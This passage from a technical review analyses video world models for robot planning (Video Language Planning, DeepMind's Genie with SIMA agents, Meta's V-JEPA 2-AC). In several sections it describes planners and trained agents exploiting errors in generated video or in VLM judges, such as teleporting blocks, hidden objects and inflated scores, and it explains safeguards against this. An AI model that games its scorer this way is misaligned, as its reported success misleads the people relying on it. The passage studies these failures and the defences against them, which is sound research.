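These scores rose at every step. They depend on where the blocks really were, so they would have stalled or fallen if the extra search had mainly found errors in the video model. At this scale, then, the search found more good clips than bad ones, at least with the safeguard described below. The result doesn't extend to the 16-clip plans, which the robot never carried out from start to finish and which leave far more room for errors to build up.

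### Which goals VLP could handle

In principle, VLP accepts any goal that fits in a sentence, but the tests were narrower. Du and colleagues trained the Language Table models on about 20,000 long recordings, half simulated and half real, that covered several hundred goals. For testing, they picked three goals that were easy to score automatically. The scorer's training data therefore already included examples of successful work toward the test goals. Du and colleagues also trained separate models for each type of robot.

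Video Language Planning generalised to some new objects and settings. It moved a rubber donut, a rubber cupcake and a wooden hexagon to a corner of the table, though none of them had been in its training data, and it worked on a robot in another building with different lighting. With internet images and videos of human activity added to the mobile arm's training data, the planner also handled some new tasks with unfamiliar objects.

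That mixture also produced an odd failure. Given the instruction "pick up octopus toy" and no training examples of the toy, the video model turned the robot's gripper into octopus arms. UniSim similarly turned a table into a sink. In both cases, the model changed the scene to fit an instruction that named something it had no examples of in that scene.

### Teleporting blocks and hidden ones

Du and colleagues saw objects appear, disappear or jump to new places in some of the generated videos, though they describe this as infrequent. They also report that the search could get falsely high scores by exploiting clips in which key objects teleported to their target locations or the last frame hid an undesirable part of the scene.

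These exploits depend on different errors. When a block teleports into line, the last frame shows a normal, nearly finished table, and the scorer correctly estimates that few steps remain. The error is in the frames between the first and last, which the scorer isn't given. When the robot's arm covers a misplaced block, the video may be physically possible, since an arm can pass in front of a block. The error is then in the scorer, which treats the hidden block as if it no longer needed to be moved.

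The search can make both errors worse. The next clip is generated from the last frame alone, so a teleported block continues from its new position, and a covered block may be lost for good because nothing in that frame shows it is there. The error also puts the plan ahead of the others, so at the next replacement round the planner copies it over the weakest plan. With only two plans running, this deletes the one without the error.

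Replanning during execution limits the effect of such errors. Suppose the plan has a red star jump into line. The policy receives a target image with the star already in line and fails to reach that state in a few commands. The next search then starts from a camera image that shows the star in its original position. On a table of blocks, this wastes time but breaks nothing, though the next search could make the same error.

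Some errors in the generated video do no harm. Du and colleagues show generated frames that are misaligned with the real board and have many artefacts around its edges. The policy still made the right push, because it needs only the part of the image relevant to the next movement.

### The score-jump threshold

To keep the search from exploiting these errors, Du and colleagues discard any clip that improves the score too much, because real progress comes gradually and a very large gain from one short clip is probably false. The largest improvement they allow per clip is 50 steps on Language Table and 15 on a two-armed robot that stacks bowls and cups. The check takes almost no extra computation because the planner has already computed the scores.

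In the invented example, suppose clip 4 instead shows the red star vanishing and reappearing in line, which lowers the estimate from 120 steps to 55. Without the limit, the planner would choose this clip, since its gain is 65 and clip 1's is only 14. Instead, it discards clip 4 and appends clip 1.

Now suppose that the star slides halfway to the line although the arm never touches it, and the estimate falls to 85. The clip's gain of 35 passes the check and is larger than the gain of any realistic clip in the table. The limit removes the most extreme errors, but the planner still picks the remaining clip with the largest gain, so it will favor false gains of 20 or 40 steps. Over 16 rounds, such clips could take hundreds of steps off the estimate without setting off the check.

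Du and colleagues don't state how the scorer's steps relate to video frames, so it is unclear how much progress the limit of 50 steps allows. If a step is one frame, an ordinary clip gains about 16 steps, and a clip can show three times the normal progress and still pass. If a step is one robot command, the simulated robot issues 64 per clip, and the limit would reject ordinary good clips. The first reading seems more likely, since the search worked.

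The limit is a weaker defence against hidden objects. If seven blocks are in line and the arm covers the eighth, the scorer's estimate omits only the work left on that block, which may well take fewer than 50 steps.

It can also reject real progress. Suppose the arm hides several finished blocks in the starting image, so the scorer estimates that 120 steps remain, which is too many. In the next clip the arm moves aside and reveals the blocks, and the estimate drops to 60. The planner discards the clip even though everything in it is physically possible. The same could happen whenever a single action resolves much of the uncertainty about the remaining work, such as opening the drawer that contains the object the robot is looking for.

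Du and colleagues chose a limit of 50 by looking at plans made with different limits and picking the highest at which long plans still looked physically plausible. This method can't reveal errors that look plausible, such as a block that slides slightly too far after a real push. It also didn't use the robot's success rate, which the limit is meant to protect.

Neither the original paper nor the conference version by Du and colleagues compares VLP with and without the limit. They tested VLP without the scorer, with smaller searches and with other ways of extracting actions, but they don't report how many clips the limit removed, how many of those were really false, or how often a teleport got through. The limit may therefore have been essential to the results above, or it may have made little difference. The comparison would have been feasible, since running each plan in the simulator can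 show which gains were real.

### Scorers that look at more than the last frame

Du and colleagues suggest giving the scorer the whole video, or several camera views, instead of one image. Later work on VLMs as judges supports their concern about scoring from one image. *PROGRESSLM* (2026) tested 14 VLMs on estimating a task's progress from a single observation, as VLP's scorer does. The models struggled with this, as their estimates shifted with the viewpoint and the form of the input, and they handled unanswerable cases poorly. The estimates became robust only after training specifically for this skill. VLP's scorer had such training, though only on successful recordings.

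A VLM can misjudge progress even with a longer view of the video. *D&A* (2026) describes VLMs that report progress in videos of failed attempts because they are biased toward judging that the task is going well. To correct this, it has the VLM describe what happens in the video and write down what complete success would look like before giving a score.

*Generalizable Dense Reward for Long-Horizon Robotic Tasks* (Yong, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) relies on the same assumption as VLP's threshold, that real progress is smooth. A VLM rates a simulated robot's progress from 0 to 1 at each step, and a filter removes any rating far above the median of its neighbours. For example, it removes the 0.9 from the series 0.1, 0.1, 0.9, 0.2, 0.2. This works well when the VLM briefly mistakes another object for the target. It would not work when an object teleports in a generated video, because the object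 stays in its new place. The ratings would be 0.1, 0.1, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, and the filter would delay the false credit by one step at most. VLP's threshold is better suited to that case because it responds to the jump whether or not the high score lasts.

The most direct follow-up comes from Fu, Nan and colleagues (2026), in *NovaPlan*, who use VLP's form of search with newer video generators and GPT-5.2 as the judge. The judge sees the last frame of each clip together with an image that traces how the object moved during the clip. It applies a fixed order of checks:

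| Check | Score if the clip fails |
|---|---|
| The right object moves | 0 |
| Nothing melts, deforms, teleports or appears from nowhere | At most 0.1 |
| The motion matches the instruction | At most 0.2 |
| The last frame shows the intended result | Below 0.2 |

A clip that passes every check scores between 0.3 and 1, so a clip in which a block teleports can't win, however good its last frame looks, and real progress isn't penalised for being large. When Fu and colleagues removed the motion image and gave the judge only frames, the share of valid choices fell from 98.8% to 42.4%. They attribute this to final frames that look like the goal but would have required motion that never happened. This is the closest result to the missing ablation, although the video models and judge differ from VLP's.

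Fu and colleagues also built a VLP-style planner to compare with NovaPlan. It used the same video generators and method of turning video into motion, but scored clips by the VLM's estimate of progress toward the final goal. In ten real-robot trials per task, it matched NovaPlan at finding an object hidden in a drawer. It did worse at stacking blocks and sorting them by colour, where the real scene drifted from the prediction and later placements no longer fitted, and it needed two to three times as many planning calls. The difference can't be attributed to NovaPlan's better checks alone, because NovaPlan also regenerates its video from the latest camera image before each action and tries to repair failed steps. Fu and colleagues warn that a clip can pass these checks and still be physically wrong, and they would not run the robot unsupervised.

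## The Genie models, goal-directed agents in generated worlds

Video Language Planning uses its video model to compare possible futures before a robot moves. Google DeepMind's Genie models instead generate a world, frame by frame, that a person or an AI agent can move around in. An agent pursues a goal there much as it would in a video game. In the published agent experiments, researchers give the goal to the agent, and the Genie model only generates the agent's surroundings. DeepMind announced the first Genie in February 2024, Genie 2 that December, Genie 3 in August 2025 and Genie 4 on 27 October 2026.

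### Inferring actions from unlabelled video

Internet video rarely includes a record of the actions that produced it. UniSim filled this gap with captions and robot recordings. In *Genie*, Bruce, Dennis and colleagues (2024) trained a network to infer the actions from the video itself.

The Genie team started with 55 million 16-second clips of 2D platform games, in which a character runs and jumps through a level seen from the side. Many clips showed menus or streamers' faces. They rated 10,000 videos by hand, trained a small classifier on the ratings and used it to select 6.8 million clips, about 30,000 hours of play. In a test with a smaller model, training on the selected clips gave better video than training on all 55 million.

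The finished model has 10.7 billion parameters in three parts. The first, a video tokenizer, compresses each 160-by-90-pixel frame into roughly 900 tokens, each one of 1,024 possible codes.

The second part, the latent action model, infers the actions. Its encoder takes the frames so far and the next frame, and outputs one of eight codes. Its decoder gets only the earlier frames and the code, and has to reconstruct the next frame. Suppose a character stands at the edge of a gap. The earlier frames don't show whether the character is about to jump, step back or wait, so a code that conveys this helps the decoder most. The encoder can't pass on the whole next frame, because a choice among eight codes carries only 3 bits, while a frame's 900 tokens can carry about 9,000.

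The third and largest part is the dynamics model, which predicts the next frame's tokens from the past frames' tokens and the latent actions. During training, Bruce and colleagues hid at least half of the input tokens on average and had the model predict them. The model generates a new frame by filling in the frame's tokens over 25 passes.

After training, the only part of the latent action model that Genie needs is its list of eight codes. A player supplies a starting image and picks a number from 0 to 7, and the dynamics model generates the next frame. Players learn what each number does by trying it. Bruce and colleagues found that each number had a consistent effect across very different starting images, such as moving left, moving right, jumping or doing nothing. They also trained a 2.5-billion-parameter version on robot videos without the motor commands. It learned consistent codes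 for moving the arm down, up and left, and its generated videos showed a bag of chips deforming.

To measure how much the codes affect the video, they used a standard score of how closely two images match, called PSNR:

controllability = match to the true frame with inferred actions − match to the true frame with random actions

On platform games, the difference was 1.91 when the latent action model took raw pixels as input and 1.33 when it took tokens, which suggests that the tokenizer discards some information about movement. However, this is a weak test of forecasting, because the encoder infers each action from the frame that the model then predicts.

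Eight discrete actions would be convenient for a planner, but they may not represent only what the player controls, because the encoder learns to encode whatever best explains the next frame. If a code partly captured an enemy's movement, a planner searching over codes could choose a future in which the enemy steps aside, even though no button makes it do so. Bruce and colleagues report no such case, and eight codes leave little room for one. They did find that using more codes had a benefit, but it made the model harder to play.

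### From latent actions to real controls

A latent action has no built-in connection to a real control. Code 2 may make a character run right in every generated level, but a game accepts key presses and a robot accepts motor commands. Finding out which key press or motor command corresponds to code 2 requires at least some recordings labeled with the true actions.

Bruce and colleagues tested this step in CoinRun, a platform game with computer-generated levels that Genie had almost certainly not been trained on. They used the latent action model to label videos of an expert player with codes, then trained a policy to predict the expert's next code from the current images. To translate codes into real actions, they took a small set of recordings that included the expert's real actions and listed all the actions that occurred with each code. When the policy output a code, the program drew one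 action from that code's list.

Suppose code 2 appears 40 times in the labelled recordings, and the expert pressed "right" in 36 of those steps and "right and jump" in the other 4. When the policy chooses code 2, the program then presses "right" alone 90% of the time, whatever is on the screen. If the character needs to jump at a gap, the policy has to choose a different code.

With as few as 200 labelled expert samples, this policy solved as many levels as one trained directly on the expert's real actions. The translation ignores the current image, so the policy's skill must come mostly from the inferred codes. This is good evidence that the codes capture information useful for control.

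The experiment did not use the predictions of Genie's dynamics model, though. The policy imitated an expert in the real game, which was in the same genre as the training videos. On a robot, a code for "left" might cover movements of both 1 cm and 3 cm, so drawing from a list of past commands would be too imprecise for picking up a small object.

### Genie 2 to Genie 4

The next models moved to 3D worlds and ordinary game controls. *Genie 2* (Parker-Holder, Ball and colleagues, 2024) starts from a single image and responds to keyboard and mouse. It compresses video into a latent space and generates each new frame by diffusion, using the same guidance method that UniSim used to strengthen the effect of actions. *Genie 3* (Parker-Holder and Fruchter, 2025) added text prompts that change a world while it runs, for instance by altering the weather or introducing a character. Genie 4 also generates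 sound and speech.

| Model | Controls | Length of interaction | Memory | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genie | Eight inferred actions | No figure given | 16 frames | About 1 frame per second |
| Genie 2 | Keyboard and mouse | Up to a minute, mostly 10 to 20 seconds in the examples | Can redraw places that left the view, no figure given | Real time only in a lower-quality version |
| Genie 3 | Keyboard and mouse, plus text prompts | A few minutes | About one minute | 24 frames per second |
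| Genie 4 | Keyboard and mouse, plus text prompts | About a minute | No figure given | Real time |

Outside reports are somewhat less favourable about how long the generated worlds stay coherent. Engadget's *Google DeepMind's Genie 3 can dynamically alter the state of its simulated worlds* reports that Genie 2 often began to hallucinate well before its 60-second limit. TweakTown's *Genie 3's AI-generated worlds fall apart after a few minutes, Google admits* reports that Google acknowledged at a game developers' conference in 2026 that Genie 3's worlds lose coherence after a few minutes.

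DeepMind supports its claims about physics mainly with selected clips. Parker-Holder and colleagues show gravity, smoke, water and bursting balloons in Genie 2. In *Genie 4*, Hadsell, Rivas and Qi (2026) advertise "advanced physics" and natural human motion. Google DeepMind's *Genie 4*, the model's main web page, describes colliding objects and flowing water, but says the recordings are illustrative and shortened, and gives no results on benchmarks of physical accuracy.

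DeepMind has also disclosed much less about how it built these models than about the first one. The Genie 2 and Genie 3 posts and the Genie 4 page don't state the number of parameters, the amount of training video, or whether the keyboard and mouse labels were recorded during play or inferred by a network. This matters for a planner because recorded and inferred controls can contain different kinds of errors, and outsiders can't tell which situations the training data cover.

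### SIMA's goals in generated worlds

DeepMind's demonstrations use SIMA, an agent that follows written instructions in 3D games by looking at the screen and operating a keyboard and mouse. In one Genie 2 world, Parker-Holder and colleagues placed SIMA in front of two houses and told it to open the blue door in one run and the red door in another. In a second world, a cave with three archways, they told it to go up the stairs, to go where the plants were, and to go to the middle door. They also used SIMA to test Genie 2 by sending the agent behind a house to see whether the model could generate a consistent view from there.

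These clips show that one generated world can be used for several goals chosen afterwards. Parker-Holder and colleagues don't report the number of attempts, so we can't tell how often the agent succeeds. An agent that chose between the two doors at random would reach the requested one half the time.

Parker-Holder and Fruchter repeated the exercise in Genie 3, giving SIMA several goals in each world. The agent sent navigation actions to the model, which generated the next frames without receiving the goal. This separation is valuable because the goal can't directly bias the generated frames toward the agent's success. Genie 3's longer memory also allowed longer sequences of actions, but the post gives no success rates.

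The first quantitative results came with the agent's next version, *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025). The team built it by training a small Gemini model, one of Google's general-purpose models, on recordings of people playing games. Unlike its predecessor, SIMA 2 can reason in words before acting. When told to go to the house coloured like a ripe tomato, it works out that this means the red house and walks there. The team first tried it in a range of realistic Genie 3 worlds, where it did well, particularly at navigation, though it had trained only in games and research environments. They report this first test through examples, without a success rate.

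SIMA 2 then practised in Genie 3. The practice tasks, such as finding a lollipop in a candy store, took place in urban scenes, and the test tasks, such as walking to a red mushroom, took place in natural ones. A separate Gemini model scored each attempt from 0 to 100, with 50 or more counting as success. The rubric covered completing the task and avoiding unnecessary actions. SIMA 2 then trained on its own scored attempts. Its scores rose on nearly all the urban tasks, often by 25 points or more, and on most of the natural ones.

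The score can rise by 25 points without the agent succeeding more often. A rise from 20 to 45 still counts as failure, and a rise from 60 to 85 may only mean that the agent took a more direct route.

The gain on natural scenes is the better evidence, because the agent had not practised there. But Genie 3 generated those scenes too, and the test still relied on Gemini's scores. If SIMA 2 learned a habit that works only in Genie 3, or one that Gemini scores too highly, both sets of scores could have risen. UniSim's policy training had the same weakness. Searching for an object may also be easier in a generated world than in a game with a fixed map, where the agent has to find a path that leads to the object. Genie 3 creates unseen areas as the agent walks, so if the world's description mentions red mushrooms, the model might generate one on almost any path.

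The SIMA Team ran a stronger test of the same training method in ASKA, a commercial game about building a Viking village, which SIMA 2 had not trained on. On a fixed set of tasks, the agent at first scored above 50 on less than a quarter of them and eventually on all of them. In a second experiment, Gemini also chose the practice tasks, and the team then guided the resulting agent through the game by hand. It got much further than the original SIMA 2 and built a shelter within an hour. ASKA's own rules determine whether a shelter gets built, so generous scoring by a judge can't account for that result. The result supports the training method, but it doesn't show whether practice in Genie 3 helps outside Genie 3.

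### Acting in a world without searching over futures

DeepMind has not published an experiment in which a planner searches over possible futures inside a Genie model. The agent takes an action, the model generates the result, and the agent has to continue from there, whereas CEM can try many actions in imagination before choosing one. SIMA 2 plans by reasoning in words. In some game experiments, a larger Gemini model also reviewed recent video at intervals and gave SIMA 2 its next instruction, but it didn't generate possible futures either.

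Some of the parts needed for a search already exist. Parker-Holder and colleagues started several Genie 2 videos from the same frame and had a person take different actions in each. A planner could do this automatically. Gemini already scores attempts for SIMA 2, so it could presumably score imagined ones too. Bruce and colleagues mention earlier work that used latent actions for planning, but they used their own latent actions for imitation.

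Speed was a serious obstacle to planning with the first Genie. Trying every sequence of four actions would require 8 + 64 + 512 + 4,096 = 4,680 frames, which would take 78 minutes at one frame per second, to look only 0.4 seconds ahead. Genie 3 is much faster, but a single copy running in real time would still take more than eight minutes to compare 100 futures of five seconds each, so a planner would need to run many copies in parallel.

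In this work, the agent can pursue varied goals because it understands language, and the Genie model supplies unfamiliar places in which to practise or be tested. A policy trained there could still learn to exploit the model's errors, but DeepMind does not report looking for such cases. TechTalks' *The promise and limitations of DeepMind's Genie 3* (2025) takes the broad talk of training agents as a sign that DeepMind does not yet know the model's true use. A specialised use followed in February 2026, when the self-driving car company Waymo built a driving simulator on Genie 3, according to Wikipedia's *Genie (world model)*.

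### What the admitted faults mean for an agent

Parker-Holder and Fruchter state that agents in Genie 3 can perform only a limited range of actions directly. A text prompt can make it rain or add a new character, but the agent doesn't necessarily make these changes itself. An agent can therefore learn to walk to a kettle more easily than to pick it up and pour, so a good score in these worlds is mostly evidence of how well the agent navigates.

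According to Genie 4's page, visual details and objects can drift, especially in longer simulations, after several complex prompts or when the user moves around a scene. *Google's Genie 4 creates worlds you can walk through* (Popular AI, 2026) gives the example of a visitor who turns a corner in a castle and returns to find an extra tower. Suppose an agent has to return to a blue door that has since turned green. If it correctly remembers the way, it fails the task, while an agent that wanders may find another blue door and pass. Training on many such episodes would teach an agent to rely less on memory. It could even learn to look away and back until the object it wants appears.

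The physics can be wrong too. When Google opened Genie 3 to paying subscribers in January 2026, Rivas, Breece and Chambers (2026) warned in *Project Genie* that its worlds might not always follow real-world physics. A slightly wrong splash in a puddle hardly matters for a walking agent, but a robot learning to slide a glass across a table needs the friction to be right. If the generated glass stops too early, the robot learns to push too hard. Testing in an inaccurate world can also fail a sound policy or pass one that would break the glass.

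Rivas and colleagues also report characters that are sometimes hard to control or respond late. If the view turns half a second after the agent presses the key, the agent may press again and turn too far. It can learn to compensate for the delay, but it would then turn too little on a machine that responds at once.

Other limits restrict which tasks are worth setting. Project Genie capped each generation at 60 seconds, and Genie 4 supports about a minute, which rules out a task such as tidying a whole room. Neither Genie 3 nor Genie 4 reproduces real places exactly, so an agent can't learn the layout of a particular warehouse from them. Both also simulate interactions among several independent agents poorly, and a robot trained among generated pedestrians might learn to expect people to move out of its way. Legible text often appears only if the world's description includes it. In ordinary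 games, SIMA 2 uses on-screen text well, and it worked out how to use a suction tool from the words "ABSORB" and "HOLD". But it may be unable to find a pharmacy by its sign in a generated street.

### Gemini's part in Genie 4

According to Google DeepMind, Genie 4 relies on Gemini Omni to anchor the simulation in real-world appearance and behaviour, and on other Gemini models for the reasoning that helps keep it coherent and continuous. These other models interpret the user's prompts and make plans as the world changes. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *空气动力学、碰撞都能模拟* (2026), describes the process as a loop in which Gemini observes the scene, splits a goal into steps, tracks progress in the generated frames and confirms that each step is complete.

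DeepMind has also tried this arrangement for robotics. In the demonstration, Gemini 4 Argon writes a detailed plan for a task, and Genie 4 receives the steps as text captions while it generates the video. On the demonstration page, DeepMind calls the result "an infinite playground for robotics simulations" and does not mention motor commands or a robot that carried out the plan.

Genie 3 received SIMA's actions but not its goal. In the robotics demonstration, Genie 4 receives captions describing the steps toward the goal, which makes it more like UniPi's video generator. Suppose the caption says that the gripper lifts a tube out of a rack, but in the current frame the gripper is a centimetre to one side of the tube. An accurate simulator would show the gripper missing the tube. A video model that follows its captions closely might instead move the tube into the gripper, and Gemini, checking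 the new frame, would then mark the step as complete.

DeepMind does not report whether Genie 4 makes such errors. The risk depends on what the captions describe. A caption that starts a rainstorm leaves the agent to deal with the rain, but one that describes the agent succeeding could produce that success regardless of what the agent does. Anyone using Genie 4 to test an agent would have to exclude captions that describe the agent's success.

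Coherence is also different from action accuracy. A world can stay consistent for a full minute and still move the arm 3 cm when the command was for 2 cm. Popular AI asks whether Genie 4 maintains a reliable world or mainly predicts what one should look like next, and TechRadar's *Google's new Genie 4 'world model' looks incredible* argues that generating convincing fake worlds doesn't show an understanding of the real one. In practice, an agent needs its actions to have the right effects, and the Genie 4 page gives no measurement of this, with or without Gemini's help.

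A basic test would start Genie 4 from the first frame of a recorded game or robot run, repeat the recorded actions and compare the generated outcome with the real one. Repeating the test with Gemini's captions would show whether they make the predictions more accurate or only make the outcomes look more successful. Only selected testers had access at launch (Gangwar, 2026, *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move like real life*). Google has since opened the model to some subscribers and to developers, so outside researchers may be able to run at least the test with game controls. The robot test would first need a way to feed motor commands into the model, which DeepMind has not described.

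## V-JEPA 2, planning robot arm movements toward a goal image

Researchers at Meta built V-JEPA 2-AC (video joint-embedding predictive architecture 2, action-conditioned) to search over possible futures, which the published Genie experiments do not do. For each candidate arm movement, the model predicts a representation of the next camera image, and a planner picks the movement whose prediction is closest to a goal image. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of the model on robot arms in two labs that contributed no training data.

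### The argument against predicting pixels

Yann LeCun, a member of the V-JEPA 2 team, proposed the JEPA idea in 2022. *Embodied AI Agents* describes his proposal as a form of MPC. Assran and colleagues argue that a video generator has to generate details nobody could predict, such as the position of each blade of grass. A representation can keep the path of a moving ball and leave out the grass.

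Generating video is slow, and the V-JEPA 2 paper suggests this may be why earlier work on action-conditioned video models tended to evaluate how good the video looked instead of how well a robot could plan with it.

The first argument works only if the unpredictable details are unimportant. For example, a tall box may tip left or right when the gripper pushes it, and the direction is unpredictable but matters a great deal for the task. V-JEPA 2-AC makes one prediction per action, so it can't represent both outcomes. *What Drives Success in Physical Planning with Joint-Embedding Predictive World Models?* (Terver, Yang et al., 2025) describes this as a limitation of the whole class of models, since a predictor trained on squared error learns the average of the possible futures. A planner could then choose the push because the average lies near the goal, even though neither real outcome does.

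### Stage one: filling in hidden parts of a video

The first stage trains the encoder on more than 1 million hours of video, much of it from YouTube, along with 1 million still images. It uses no robot actions. Training cuts each clip into small blocks, two frames deep and 16 by 16 pixels across, and hides some of them. The encoder, which has 1 billion parameters, turns the visible blocks into vectors. A small predictor network then has to fill in the vectors for the hidden blocks:

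loss = | predicted vectors for hidden blocks − vectors computed from the full clip |

The bars stand for the L1 distance, which adds up the absolute differences between the numbers.

This loss alone would allow the encoder to give every video the same vectors, which would make prediction perfect but the encoder useless. This failure is called representation collapse. To prevent it, a second copy of the encoder computes the target vectors. Its weights are a slow running average of the first encoder's weights, and the loss doesn't adjust them directly.

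### Stage two: adding the robot's actions

In the second stage, Assran and colleagues froze the encoder and trained a new predictor with about 300 million parameters on under 62 hours of video from Droid, a public dataset in which people remotely operate a Franka arm with a two-finger gripper. The training data had no task labels or rewards and included both failed and successful attempts. Including failures could help reduce the optimism that Guo and colleagues blamed on datasets made up mostly of successes.

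Each training clip lasts four seconds and contains 16 frames. Seven numbers describe the arm in each frame: three for the gripper's position, three for its orientation and one for how far it is open. An action is the change in these numbers from one frame to the next. The predictor receives the frames, arm states and actions so far, and predicts the representation of the next frame.

Training adds two losses together:

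teacher-forcing loss = average of | predicted next frame − actual next frame |

rollout loss = | frame predicted two steps ahead − actual frame |

Both losses compare representations. In the first, the predictor always uses real past frames, but during a longer plan it must use its own predictions. The second loss prepares it for this by feeding one prediction back in before it predicts the following frame.

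Terver and colleagues later found a bug in the rollout loss, fixed it, and retrained the model for their own comparisons. The bug probably had little effect on the main robot results, because the planner in those experiments looked only one step ahead.

### One control step

Suppose the arm is above a table and the goal image shows the gripper closed around a cup. The frozen encoder turns the current image and the goal image into grids of 16 by 16 patches, with 1,408 numbers per patch. The planner then looks for the action *a* with the lowest cost:

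cost(*a*) = | P(*a*, current arm state, current image) − goal image |

P is the predictor, and both images stand for their representations.

CEM runs for 10 rounds. Each round tests 800 candidate actions and keeps the best 10, so a full search makes 8,000 predictions and takes 16 seconds on one graphics card. The robot executes the resulting action, and the next search starts when the movement finishes.

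Assran and colleagues plotted the cost for one reaching task in which the correct action was a 10 cm movement. The cost formed a fairly smooth bowl, which makes the search easy, but its lowest point was at a movement of about 5 cm in the right direction, half the correct distance. With replanning, an arm following this estimate would still reach the goal, though in more steps.

### Results in two unseen labs

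The comparison system, Octo, is an open-source policy that maps images directly to actions. It was pretrained on over 1 million robot trajectories, and Assran and colleagues fine-tuned it on all of Droid, using images from up to 20 time steps later as goals. V-JEPA 2-AC's predictor was trained on 23,000 trajectories. The table averages results from the two labs, with 10 trials per task in each lab.

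| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2-AC |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
| Move while holding a cup | 15% | 75% |
| Move while holding a box | 70% | 75% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up and place a box | 10% | 65% |

On most tasks, the lead over Octo is too large to be due to chance. The exact success rates are much less certain. With 13 successes in 20 trials, the true rate for grasping a cup could plausibly be anywhere from 41% to 85%.

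The robot succeeded far more often at picking up and placing the box than at grasping it, though the longer task seems to include the shorter one. Assran and colleagues don't explain this. The two grasps may not have been equally hard, because the positions of the objects and the arm varied between trials and the longer task came with extra goal images.

To lift the cup, the robot put one finger inside it and gripped the rim, so a small error in position made it miss. It could grasp the box in many more ways, but had to open its fingers wide enough to fit around it.

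### The comparison with Cosmos

Assran and colleagues also tested the same planning method with a video generator, NVIDIA's Cosmos. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter version on Droid to respond to robot actions. Both models ran on the same type of graphics card in one of the labs, with 10 trials per task.

| | Cosmos | V-JEPA 2-AC |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates per round | 80 | 800 |
| Time per action | 4 minutes | 16 seconds |
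| Reach a position | 80% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 0% | 60% |
| Grasp a box | 20% | 20% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 0% | 80% |
| Pick up and place a box | 0% | 50% |

Both searches ran for 10 rounds, with Cosmos taking about 0.3 seconds per prediction and V-JEPA 2-AC about 2 milliseconds. A full pick-and-place attempt takes 18 actions, which requires 72 minutes of planning with Cosmos and about 5 minutes with V-JEPA 2-AC.

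The success rates are harder to interpret. The comparison favored Cosmos as a test of what a robot can do in a given time, because Cosmos got 15 times as long per action. But a fair test of which model predicts better would have both search the same number of candidates, and Assran and colleagues give no results for V-JEPA 2-AC with the 80 that Cosmos used. Part of V-JEPA 2-AC's lead may therefore come from its larger search.

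The planner also measured distance to the goal in each model's own latent space. Cosmos's latent space has to preserve enough detail to reconstruct the video, including lighting and texture, so even a correct prediction from Cosmos could get a misleading score.

The V-JEPA team tuned both models. They made some effort with Cosmos, lowering its learning rate, removing a source of randomness from its video input, and raising the training noise because the model made poor use of the starting image at lower noise. But they knew their own model better, and they describe this as the first reported attempt to control a robot with Cosmos, so they had no outside result to check theirs against. The experiment is good evidence that V-JEPA 2-AC was the more practical planner at the time, but weak evidence that predicting representations beats predicting video in general.

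A later navigation experiment better isolates the choice of latent space. In *V-JEPA 2.1*, Mur-Labadia, Muckley and colleagues (2026) started from a planner that predicts future views with a diffusion model over compressed images. They then trained a similar diffusion model on representations from V-JEPA 2.1, an improved encoder. Planning time fell from 103 seconds to 11 because each prediction needed 8 denoising steps instead of at least 128. The average error in the planned path barely changed, from 3.03 to 2.98 on their scale.

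### How arbitrary the goals were

V-JEPA 2 could plan toward different goal images without retraining, but the goals covered only a few kinds of arm movement with a cup or a box, and people had to prepare the images carefully. Meta's *Introducing V-JEPA 2* describes the model more broadly, as able to handle unfamiliar objects in new environments when goal images specify the task.

Pick-and-place needed three goal images. The first showed the gripper holding the object, the second showed the object near its destination, and the third showed it in place. The planner worked toward the first image for 4 steps, the second for 10 and the third for 4. It followed this schedule whether or not the robot had succeeded so far, so it would move on to the second image even if the gripper had missed the object.

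A planner that looks one step ahead needs these intermediate images because it can only choose actions that bring it closer to the goal immediately. In an invented example, the gripper is at 20 cm on a ruler and the cup is at 0. The final image shows both at 40. Suppose the cost is the gripper's distance from its place in the image plus the cup's distance from its own:

| Situation | Gripper | Cup | Cost |
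|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 20 | 0 | 20 + 40 = 60 |
| Gripper moves 10 cm toward the cup | 10 | 0 | 30 + 40 = 70 |
| Gripper moves 10 cm away from the cup | 30 | 0 | 10 + 40 = 50 |

The planner moves the empty gripper away from the cup. After one step, the gripper is at 40, the cost is 40, and any further movement raises the cost. To find the right plan, the planner would have to look at least six steps ahead: two to reach the cup, one to close the gripper, and three to carry the cup far enough for the cost to fall below 40. Using an image of the gripper around the cup as an intermediate goal solves the problem, because the first movement toward the cup then lowers the cost.

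Whoever supplied the three images had already worked out the order of the steps. The images also showed the robot's arm in the right pose. The planner still had to find the movements between them, including the grasp, but this is much easier than planning from a picture of a tidy table. Assran and colleagues acknowledge that tasks without such images require planning further ahead, and that language would often be a more natural way to give goals.

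### Keeping the search close to the training data

Assran and colleagues limited each candidate action to a movement of about 13 cm, because larger actions were relatively rare in the training data. Droid clips have four frames per second, so each action covers a quarter of a second of an operator's movement. Moving 40 cm in that time would require a speed of 1.6 metres per second. A model trained on almost no examples of such movements might wrongly predict that they bring the gripper to the goal, and without a limit CEM could choose them because of that error.

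The range of movement is small, but its exact limit is a little unclear. The paper describes the limit as an L1 ball of radius 0.075, which means the movements along the three axes can add up to at most 7.5 cm. But it also gives a maximum of 13 cm, which would be correct if the arm could move up to 7.5 cm along each axis independently (7.5 × √3 = 13.0).

Boney and colleagues' penalty made unfamiliar plans score worse, while this limit rules some of them out. The limit is simple and adds no learned component that could itself be wrong. But it only restricts the size of the action, and a small movement can still be unfamiliar if the camera is in an unusual place or the gripper is touching an object unlike any in Droid.

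Planning one step ahead also limits how much the planner can exploit the model's errors, because the model never has to make predictions from its own earlier predictions. Assran and colleagues report no cases of exploitation, but they don't report results without the action limit or compare predictions with outcomes for failed grasps. When the gripper missed the rim of the cup, the planner may have chosen that grasp because the model wrongly predicted that it would work, but the success rates don't show whether this happened.

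### Errors in the predicted images

V-JEPA 2-AC doesn't produce images, so Assran and colleagues trained a separate decoder to turn its predictions into pictures. They gave the model the first frame of a real recording and the actions that followed. In the decoded prediction, the arm moved correctly and the shelf in the background stayed where it was. By the last frame, the cup was slightly lower than in the real video.

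This error is plausible. If the model predicts a cup's position as too low, a planner trying to match the height in the goal image will lift the real cup too high, though only slightly over one short step.

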